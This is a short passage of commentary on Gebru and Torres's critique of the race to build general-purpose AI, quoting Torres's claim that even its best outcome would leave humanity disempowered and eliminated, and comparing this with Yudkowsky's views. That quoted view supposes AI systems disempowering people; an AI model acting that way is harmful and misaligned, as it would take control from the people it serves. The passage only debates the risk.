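Gebru and Torres's best argument, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, does not depend on history. Torres also told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to build such a system would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Both statements are consistent with the views of Yudkowsky, whom Torres regards as part of the problem.
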